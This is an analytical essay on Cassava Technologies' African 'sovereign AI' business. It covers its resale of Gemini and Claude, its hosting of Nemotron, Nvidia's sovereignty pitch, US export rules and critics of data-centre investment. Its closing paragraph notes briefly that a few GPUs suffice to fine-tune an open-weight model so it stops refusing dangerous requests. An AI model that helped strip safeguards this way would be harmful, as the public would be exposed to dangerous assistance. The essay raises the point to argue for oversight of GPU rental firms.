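The models Cassava sells are American. Customers can reach several of them through one service, the Cassava AI Multi-Model Exchange, but the models run in different places.

Google normally runs its Gemini models in its own data centres. Google Distributed Cloud is a version of Google's cloud that customers can install in their own buildings (Sambi, 2026, *New innovations in Google Distributed Cloud*). In August 2025, Google made Gemini available on it in an "air-gapped" version, with no connection to outside networks, and offered a preview of a connected version (SiliconANGLE, 2025, *Gemini AI lands on Google Distributed Cloud for secure on-premises adoption*). Enterprise AI World's *Google Cloud Announces Gemini is Available on Google Distributed Cloud* lists Cassava's Liquid C2 among the early customers. Masiyiwa called the arrangement a "Distributed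 AI Cloud".

How much control this gives Cassava depends on whether its system is air-gapped or connected. Google cannot easily shut down an air-gapped system remotely or copy its data, though the customer still needs Google for updates and repairs. A connected system is more exposed to shutdown and copying. Meinhardt and colleagues class Google Distributed Cloud among the disconnected products, which customers buy partly to protect against a remote "kill switch", but note doubts about how isolated such systems are. In either form, Google owns the model and the customer cannot inspect or retrain it.

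Cassava's second Gemini deal is for consumers and has nothing to do with data sovereignty. Woodward (2025), in *Partnering with Cassava Technologies to bring Gemini to millions across Africa*, announced "data-free" access, which means that using Gemini does not count against a phone's data allowance. The questions people type still go to Google. ITWeb Africa paraphrased Masiyiwa as describing the partnership as a defining moment for Africa's digital economy.

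Claude is the hardest product to reconcile with the promise of March 2025. Cassava Technologies described its October 2026 deal to resell Claude as "another route" to the technology for African organisations. The model runs on Amazon's machines. Amazon has data centres in Cape Town, but requests from there to the Claude 4.5 models can go to Amazon data centres around the world, according to *Scale AI in South Africa using Amazon Bedrock global cross-Region inference*, from Amazon's cloud division, AWS. Amazon may handle newer Claude models differently.

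With this kind of routing, stored data and logs stay in the region where the customer made the request, and only the processing happens elsewhere, according to AWS's *Securing Amazon Bedrock cross-Region inference*. The Cape Town hospital's archive would stay in South Africa, but each record the hospital asked Claude to summarise could travel to another continent and back. AWS's *Regional availability by models* recommends global routing for customers with "no data residency constraints".

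Cassava has no say in whether Claude stays available, and access to other Anthropic models was recently cut off. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals. Anthropic disagreed with the order but complied, disabling both models for every customer (*Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026). A shared cloud service had no practical way to shut out only foreign nationals, according to The Next Web's *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models*. Access to Fable 5 returned about two weeks later, after the government relaxed the controls (Bove, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, 2026). Anthropic's older models kept working throughout.

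Cassava signed up as a reseller four months after that. In its report on the deal, DailyNews said that Washington had restricted some Anthropic products abroad, but presented this as proof of how advanced they are. A bank that builds its customer service on Claude should see the restrictions as a risk.

Nemotron comes closest to what the word "sovereign" suggests. Nvidia trained these models and publishes their weights, so Cassava can keep a copy and run it on its own GPUs. Nvidia also publishes the training data and recipes, and customers can fine-tune the models for their own purposes, according to Cassava Technologies. Nobody in the United States can switch off a copy stored in Cape Town, so existing versions would keep working even if Nvidia stopped releasing new ones. However, "locally hosted" presumably means hosted in Cape Town, wherever the customer is.

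### Control, layer by layer

In *AI Compute Sovereignty*, Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu (2025) propose judging a country's control over its computing power by how much of it is on the country's territory, who owns the data centres, and who supplies the chips, with owners and suppliers classed by nationality. They applied this method to nine large cloud providers. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that researchers, in what appears to be the same study, found AI chips in only 33 countries.

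Cassava's site passes the territorial test only for South Africa. Ownership is mixed, and the chips are American. The scheme covers only hardware, so the table adds the network, the model and the data.

| Layer | Who controls it in Cape Town | What outsiders could do |
|---|---|---|
| Land and power | South Africa | Very little |
| Network | Cassava, on its own fibre in Africa | Cut off traffic to other continents |
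| Operator | Cassava: African founder, British headquarters, some American shareholders | Apply legal or shareholder pressure |
| Chips | Cassava owns them; Nvidia designs them | Block new chips and software updates |
| Model: Nemotron | Cassava has a copy | Withhold new versions |
| Model: Gemini | Google owns it; Cassava can host it | Withhold updates; perhaps stop the connected form |
| Model: Claude | Anthropic | Switch it off |
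| Data | The customer and Cassava, if the model runs on site | With Claude, process it abroad and perhaps disclose it under US law |

African control is strongest over the land and the cables, and weakest over the chips. An American export ban would not stop the GPUs already in Cape Town, but Cassava could not replace them, and the site would fall behind as they aged. Meinhardt and colleagues report that American export controls badly delayed Kazakhstan's first supercomputer. Switching to another chip maker would mean rewriting a lot of software. African ownership of the operator could also shrink if the American and Middle Eastern investors whom Popa mentions take shares in return for their money.

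### Selling American models

Cassava sells Claude, which seems at odds with the claim that Africa should control its own AI. Pemhiwa's explanation, as before, is that customers want the best models. Cassava's product range suggests another explanation, that customers can use Claude where quality matters most and a locally hosted model where the data is sensitive.

This position is reasonable if sovereignty comes in degrees. *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* (2026) describes a range from full domestic control to "managed interdependence with foreign providers", and Meinhardt and colleagues advise governments to widen their choices without giving up access to the best models. A South African insurer could write its advertisements with Claude and process its medical claims with Nemotron in Cape Town. If Washington switched Claude off again, the insurer could move everything to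 Nemotron and accept worse results.

For that to work, Cassava needs spare GPUs when all its Claude customers want them at once, and a full site has none. Customers also need to know which of their requests leave the country. *Cassava scales its AI offerings* (Gibson, 2026) notes that the exchange offers Cassava-hosted and third-party models side by side, and that its cost-saving tool works with both. This is convenient, but an employee could easily send a patient's record abroad by picking the wrong model from a menu. Cassava could prevent this by labelling each model with the country where it runs and letting customers block the foreign ones.

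## How his case compares with Nvidia's and other arguments for sovereign AI

Jensen Huang was urging governments to build their own AI more than a year before Masiyiwa called for African computing power at Davos. He began in late 2023, according to The Economist's *Nvidia's lucrative new Artificial Intelligence customers are foreign governments*, and made the case at the World Governments Summit in Dubai in February 2024. Governments that take his advice will probably buy their chips from Nvidia.

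### What Huang tells governments

In Huang's view, a country's data holds its language, history and common sense, and a model trained on that data absorbs them. If foreigners train the model, he argues, they own something that came from the country and can charge the country to use it. He told the Dubai summit that a country must refine its own data and "cannot allow that to be done by other people", Zawya reported. VentureBeat quoted him on another occasion as saying that countries "can't afford to export their country's knowledge" and have someone else sell it back to them as AI.

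Nvidia defined sovereign AI in the same month as the Dubai speech. Lee's post on the company's blog, *What Is Sovereign AI?*, describes it as a nation's ability to produce AI with its own infrastructure, data, workforce and business networks.

In Dubai, the Emirati minister for AI asked Huang what he would do as the leader of a developing country. According to Caulfield's *NVIDIA CEO*, Huang said he would first train a large language model on the country's language and culture, and that building the infrastructure was "not that costly" and "not that hard". Masiyiwa, who has to raise the money, puts the cost of just getting started at "a few billion dollars".

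Huang moves too quickly from owning data to owning machines, because a country can do the first without the second. Kenya could train a Swahili model on rented GPUs in Frankfurt, take the finished parameters home and own them outright. A Kenyan data centre also would not stop an American company from training on Swahili text from the public internet. Local machines help mainly with data that isn't public, such as medical records, and with keeping a service running if a foreign provider withdraws.

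Huang made the argument again at Davos in January 2026, where he compared AI to roads and electricity (Nvidia, *'Largest Infrastructure Buildout in Human History'*) and called language and culture a country's "fundamental natural resource" (quoted in Markovitz and Akram, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang on how AI is becoming the next great*). By July, Nvidia had a five-part plan for governments: make AI an economic and security priority, train workers, train models on local data, support local AI companies and build AI factories (summarised in Tarre, 2026, *Nvidia pitches national AI factories for governments*). Nvidia's *How Nations Are Deploying AI for Strategic Priorities* says the factories should be "locally owned, operated and governed" and the models "subject only to local laws".

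### A country or a continent

Huang addresses individual countries, while Masiyiwa usually talks about Africa as a whole, which has no courts or parliament comparable to a country's. "Subject only to local laws" has a clear meaning within Kenya, but when a Kenyan company's data is in Cape Town, the local laws are South African. In September 2025 Masiyiwa promised an AI factory for every African country, which is much closer to Huang's version of sovereign AI. A continental network makes more economic sense, however, because few African countries have enough customers to keep thousands of GPUs busy.

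The two men also differ on who should build AI factories. Nvidia leaves this open. Its examples include state-owned telephone companies and utilities that run AI clouds, as well as government-sponsored private firms. In Masiyiwa's model, his own company builds them with investors' money, and governments are customers. An African government can therefore get an AI factory without paying for one, but it has little say over who uses it or what they pay.

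Huang warns mainly about losing culture and data, while Masiyiwa mainly fears that Africa will be left out of an industrial revolution. If Masiyiwa is right about the danger, any cheap and reliable access to AI helps, including access to an American model. Cassava's resale of Claude therefore fits Masiyiwa's argument quite well but fits Huang's badly.

Masiyiwa's and Huang's cases for sovereign AI both depend on Nvidia's chips, which Huang has no reason to emphasize. Masiyiwa has presented buying Nvidia's machines as a step towards "digital independence".

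### Nvidia as adviser, supplier and shareholder

In October 2025, Nvidia also became an investor in Cassava. Semafor's *Nvidia invests in pan-African tech firm Cassava* (2025) reports that neither company would reveal the size or nature of the investment. Over the previous year, Cassava had raised at least $310 million in equity and debt from Google, the US government's development finance agency and others. Google is also a shareholder and has its own Gemini models to sell through Cassava.

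Nvidia therefore tells African governments that they need AI factories, sells the chips for them, and owns part of a company that builds them. Cassava may spend some of Nvidia's investment on Nvidia chips. For Masiyiwa, the investment is a vote of confidence from a firm that knows the business well, and it may help him get chips when they are scarce. But it also means that Nvidia's enthusiasm for Cassava's plans is not independent evidence that they are sound.

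Nvidia hasn't tied itself to Cassava, either, so it can do well in Africa even if Cassava fails. *NVIDIA Confirms Morocco in Two African AI Compute Projects* (Whitehead, 2026) reported that one of the two projects is a 500-megawatt AI factory near Casablanca. Morocco is also one of the five countries where Masiyiwa promised a regional site. At full size, the Casablanca project would draw about 100 times as much power as Cassava's machines in Cape Town.

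### Chinese money and a data centre in Kenya

At Davos in January 2026, Masiyiwa warned that the West should not complain about Chinese investment, adding, "If you don't invest, Africa will turn to where it can get that investment." The remark makes most sense as pressure on Western investors, whose money he was seeking. It also suggests that he cares more about getting the machines built than about which country the money comes from.

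This is a reasonable order of priorities for someone worried about exclusion, but it is harder to reconcile with sovereignty. A Chinese loan would give the lender some influence, but Chinese equipment and engineers would give China more, because Chinese law can compel companies to assist the state's intelligence services, as the Institute for Security Studies' *Data centre investments are a gamble for Africa* points out.

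Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, agreed on the same panel that China would otherwise supply the capital, but he proposed a different solution. He said African governments should move their own work to the cloud and use AI, and that private investors would follow the demand. He also wanted neighbouring countries to share facilities, such as a data centre in Kenya serving several East African countries, GZERO Media reported.

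Microsoft has a business interest in Smith's example. Kenya has a deal with Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 for a $1 billion facility north of Nairobi, according to the Institute for Security Studies. Microsoft was also GZERO Media's partner in the series of events that included the panel. Still, sharing a site is a good idea for the same reason that a continental network is. One large site costs less per GPU than five small ones and is easier to keep in full use. A shared site would face the same legal obstacle as Cassava's, since Ugandan or Tanzanian public bodies may not be allowed to keep their data in Kenya.

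Government demand also has a drawback. If a ministry signs a ten-year contract so that a company can finance a data centre, taxpayers take on part of the risk that it will be too big or soon out of date.

MTN, the South African mobile operator, has a larger plan than Cassava and is less concerned with where models come from. According to *MTN targets 150MW in first phase of AI data centre push* (van Rooyen, 2026), it is aiming for 150 megawatts in a first phase, and its chief executive, Ralph Mupita, wants an open system that sends each task to the best frontier or open-weight model for it. At Cassava's ratio of 2.5 kilowatts per GPU, 150 megawatts would power 60,000 GPUs. Mupita's design resembles Cassava's exchange, which offers both local and American models. Two of Africa's big network companies therefore expect customers to want foreign models as well as African machines.

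African governments have moved towards Masiyiwa's position. A few years ago their AI policies were about ethics, digital literacy and help for start-ups. *Why African presidents are now racing on AI infrastructure* (Ndege, 2026) reports that by the Africa Forward Summit in Nairobi in May 2026 they were discussing sovereign data, regional computing capacity and models for local languages. Kenya, the host, was relying on an American and an Emirati company for its own largest project, though a government can want its data under its own law and still let foreigners build the data centre.

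### American rules for African chips

Critics of sovereign AI often argue that buying foreign chips only replaces one dependence with another. The Institute for Security Studies quotes Jonathan Hillman, who has written a book on China's digital projects abroad, as calling it a fantasy that local storage makes data safer when foreign companies provide all the equipment and support.

The best reply is that owning a chip is safer than renting one, because the GPUs in Cape Town would keep working through an export ban. That is true of the hardware, but the legal position is worse for Cassava, as became clear in November 2026.

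A new American rule on advanced chips took effect on 19 November. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that controls exports, wants to stop companies from getting round restrictions by renting chips in third countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a seller anywhere in the world now needs a licence if it knows the chips are for a data centre that provides a lot of computing power to companies from countries under an American arms embargo. China is the main target, but the embargo list has long included several African countries, such as Sudan and Zimbabwe.

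The threshold is equivalent to about 760 of the H200 chips in Cape Town, or well over a third of the site. No Zimbabwean company is likely to rent that many. But the rule can also apply when a chip's use changes after export, so the US government claims some authority over whom Cassava serves with machines it has already bought.

The rule also restores licence requirements for chips sent to three groups of countries. Egypt has long been in one of them, so Cassava's planned AI factory there will probably need American permission to receive its GPUs.

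Nvidia has added its own conditions. It has told data centre partners to sell at least 51% of their services to non-Chinese companies, according to a Financial Times report summarised in *Nvidia tells cloud partners to cap Chinese business at 49%, FT reports* (Stan, 2026). On 30 November Nvidia announced that GPU rental firms outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which verifies the identity and location of chips for American audits. Cassava is probably one of these firms. In the same announcement, Nvidia supported "first and best access" to leading chips for customers in the United States and allied countries, so African buyers may have to wait if supplies run short.

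Most of this may never affect Cassava if it has few Chinese customers and gets its licences. But a site that must satisfy American auditors is not, in Nvidia's phrase, "subject only to local laws".

### Whether the money is better spent elsewhere

The Institute for Security Studies, an African research organisation, calls data centres a gamble and mentions Cassava's fundraising as an example. Unlike roads or power stations, servers and chips need replacing every few years, which African governments cannot afford. Data centres create few permanent jobs, and about 600 million Africans have no electricity. Foreign investment in Africa fell by 42% in the first half of 2025, making companies more likely to delay or cancel projects.

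Private investors bear most of the risk in Cape Town. If Cassava has misjudged demand, its shareholders and lenders lose first, and a Zambian taxpayer loses nothing. Martindale (2026) reports in *Nvidia debuts new AI models at GTC Washington, including Nemotron 4 Super* that the price of renting cloud GPUs in Asia fell in late 2026 after the United States closed smuggling routes to China. A similar fall in Africa would hurt Cassava, although it would benefit the developers Masiyiwa wants to help.

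Electricity is different, because everyone shares the grid. Cassava's plans in South Africa would hardly affect households, since even 40,000 GPUs would need only about 100 megawatts, or roughly 0.3% of the country's peak demand. The objection about power is therefore weak against Cassava's plans, but it is a good one against the largest projects, such as the one in Casablanca, whose 500 megawatts would be about 6% of Morocco's peak demand.

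The Institute concludes that data centres seem necessary, and that Africa's real choice is how to pay for and govern them. For a cheaper route to sovereignty, it quotes the Canadian policy expert Lawrence Zhang, who recommends strict contracts, encryption and procurement rules. These would be worth having even with local data centres. But a contract cannot override an American court order or an export ban, and encryption only partly protects AI work.

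Kgothatso Meka, founder of the firm Tiego Capital, thinks Africa lacks the basics for AI. At a G20 event, speakers celebrated Africa's rise from 80 GPUs to 2,000 (the 80 is the same doubtful figure Masiyiwa heard from Nvidia). In *Africa Is Not Ready for the AI Era*, Meka calls the 2,000 "a symbolic step" and notes that India's national programme has 38,000. Only about 40% of Africans are online, and many hospitals and courts still keep their records on paper, where no AI can use them. Meka wants Africa to have its own computing power eventually, and suggests leasing it from global providers under strict local rules until then.

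UNDP's *Africa's AI Moment* (2025) responds to the argument that power must come before AI by claiming that AI "pulls infrastructure forward", because investors will pay for the electricity and cables that a digital economy needs. In the example it gives, however, the electricity came first. UNDP spent $4.5 million on clean energy between 2020 and 2024, and those systems now power computing and digital services.

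A better reply is that private investment in Cassava would not otherwise go to schools, because investors want a return. This argument is weaker for public money, since a government that subsidises an AI factory has less to spend on schools. Masiyiwa could also point out that Africans did not wait for the electricity grid before they bought mobile phones.

Siddiqi, who is optimistic about African AI, makes a more awkward criticism for Masiyiwa. In *Africa's Ambitious Machines*, a reply to Meka, Siddiqi argues that counting GPUs only makes sense for countries competing to build large language models. Smaller systems already work in Africa. Apollo Agriculture's software uses satellite images and repayment records to judge whether farmers can repay a loan, and has reached over 350,000 farmers in Kenya and Zambia. Clinics in South Africa and Zambia use AI to look for tuberculosis in chest X-rays.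 Researchers at Makerere University in Uganda built their own software to diagnose malaria from blood samples.

None of these systems had to wait for Cassava, so Masiyiwa exaggerates when he suggests that Africa will miss the AI revolution without GPUs on the continent. His warning is more convincing for products that need large language models, such as a voice assistant in Hausa, and these are what most people now mean by AI.

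### "Sovereign" as a sales word

*The sovereignty trap* (DFRLab, 2024) notes that Nvidia's May 2024 earnings report described sovereign AI as a "multibillion dollar" business, three months after the company published its definition of the term. The term has since been applied to products for uses that don't involve a nation's independence, such as managing Nvidia's supply of rack parts. *Nvidia and Palantir are selling a sovereign AI stack* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Nvidia and the American software company Palantir began selling a "sovereign AI" package for managing supply chains, with Nvidia as the first customer.

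Nvidia has also removed the word "sovereign" from some of its older pages. Caulfield's report on the Dubai speech was first titled "Every Country Needs Sovereign AI". By August 2026 the title was "Every Country Needs AI", and Nvidia had taken the word out of the text as well. The company seems to have rewritten Lee's explanation in the same way. In the 2024 version, nations invest in infrastructure to "control their own data", and in the 2026 version to "protect and use their data". Nvidia still uses the word elsewhere, such as in the title of a June 2026 post about the UK, and it gives the same advice to build AI factories whether or not it uses the word.

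All this is good reason to distrust the label, but the idea behind it could still be true even if it helps sell chips. UNDP, which doesn't sell chips, warns that if Africa doesn't own its digital foundations it will "continually pay rent to those who do". Cassava's customers will pay rent too, though to a company with an African founder. Lee's definition is also specific enough to test by asking whose infrastructure, data and workers a project uses. Cassava's project would pass in part.

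Masiyiwa needs the term "sovereign AI" less than Huang does. Masiyiwa's argument about access to computing power would be just as strong without it, and Cassava would lose little more than a product name.

### Three Mile Island and many AI factories

When Masiyiwa warned at Davos about an AI version of the Three Mile Island accident, he was criticizing a lack of leadership. He said AI "requires a lot more leadership than we are providing". He wanted honest discussion of the risks before a crisis, and said that managing them would take coordinated global action, according to GZERO Media's *The leadership challenge of governing AI*. He was also concerned that Africa and other regions have little influence over how this is done. He has some influence himself as a member of the AI for Good commission of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecommunications, according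 to ITU's *Commissioner — Strive Masiyiwa*.

Masiyiwa's call for global coordination seems to conflict with his call for AI factories in every African country, because each new site adds another operator, and perhaps another government, that would have to agree to common rules. Nvidia's ideal of models "subject only to local laws" would make such rules even harder to agree on. Masiyiwa does not seem to have explained publicly how he reconciles the two calls.

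They can be compatible, though. The most capable models need far more computing power than Cassava has or plans to have, so an agreement on building them could begin with a few American and Chinese companies. Nuclear power, Masiyiwa's own comparison, is also a precedent. Dozens of countries have reactors, and after the Chernobyl disaster of 1986 their operators set up a world association to review the safety of one another's plants. A country with its own AI factory would also have engineers who understand the technology, and could contribute more to negotiations than a country that only buys subscriptions.

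Small sites still carry some risk, because a few GPUs are enough to fine-tune an open-weight model to stop refusing dangerous requests, and more than enough to run it afterwards. Companies that rent out GPUs know who their customers are and how much computing power they use, so any global scheme would probably need their help. Masiyiwa owns such a company and could say what checks on his customers he would accept.
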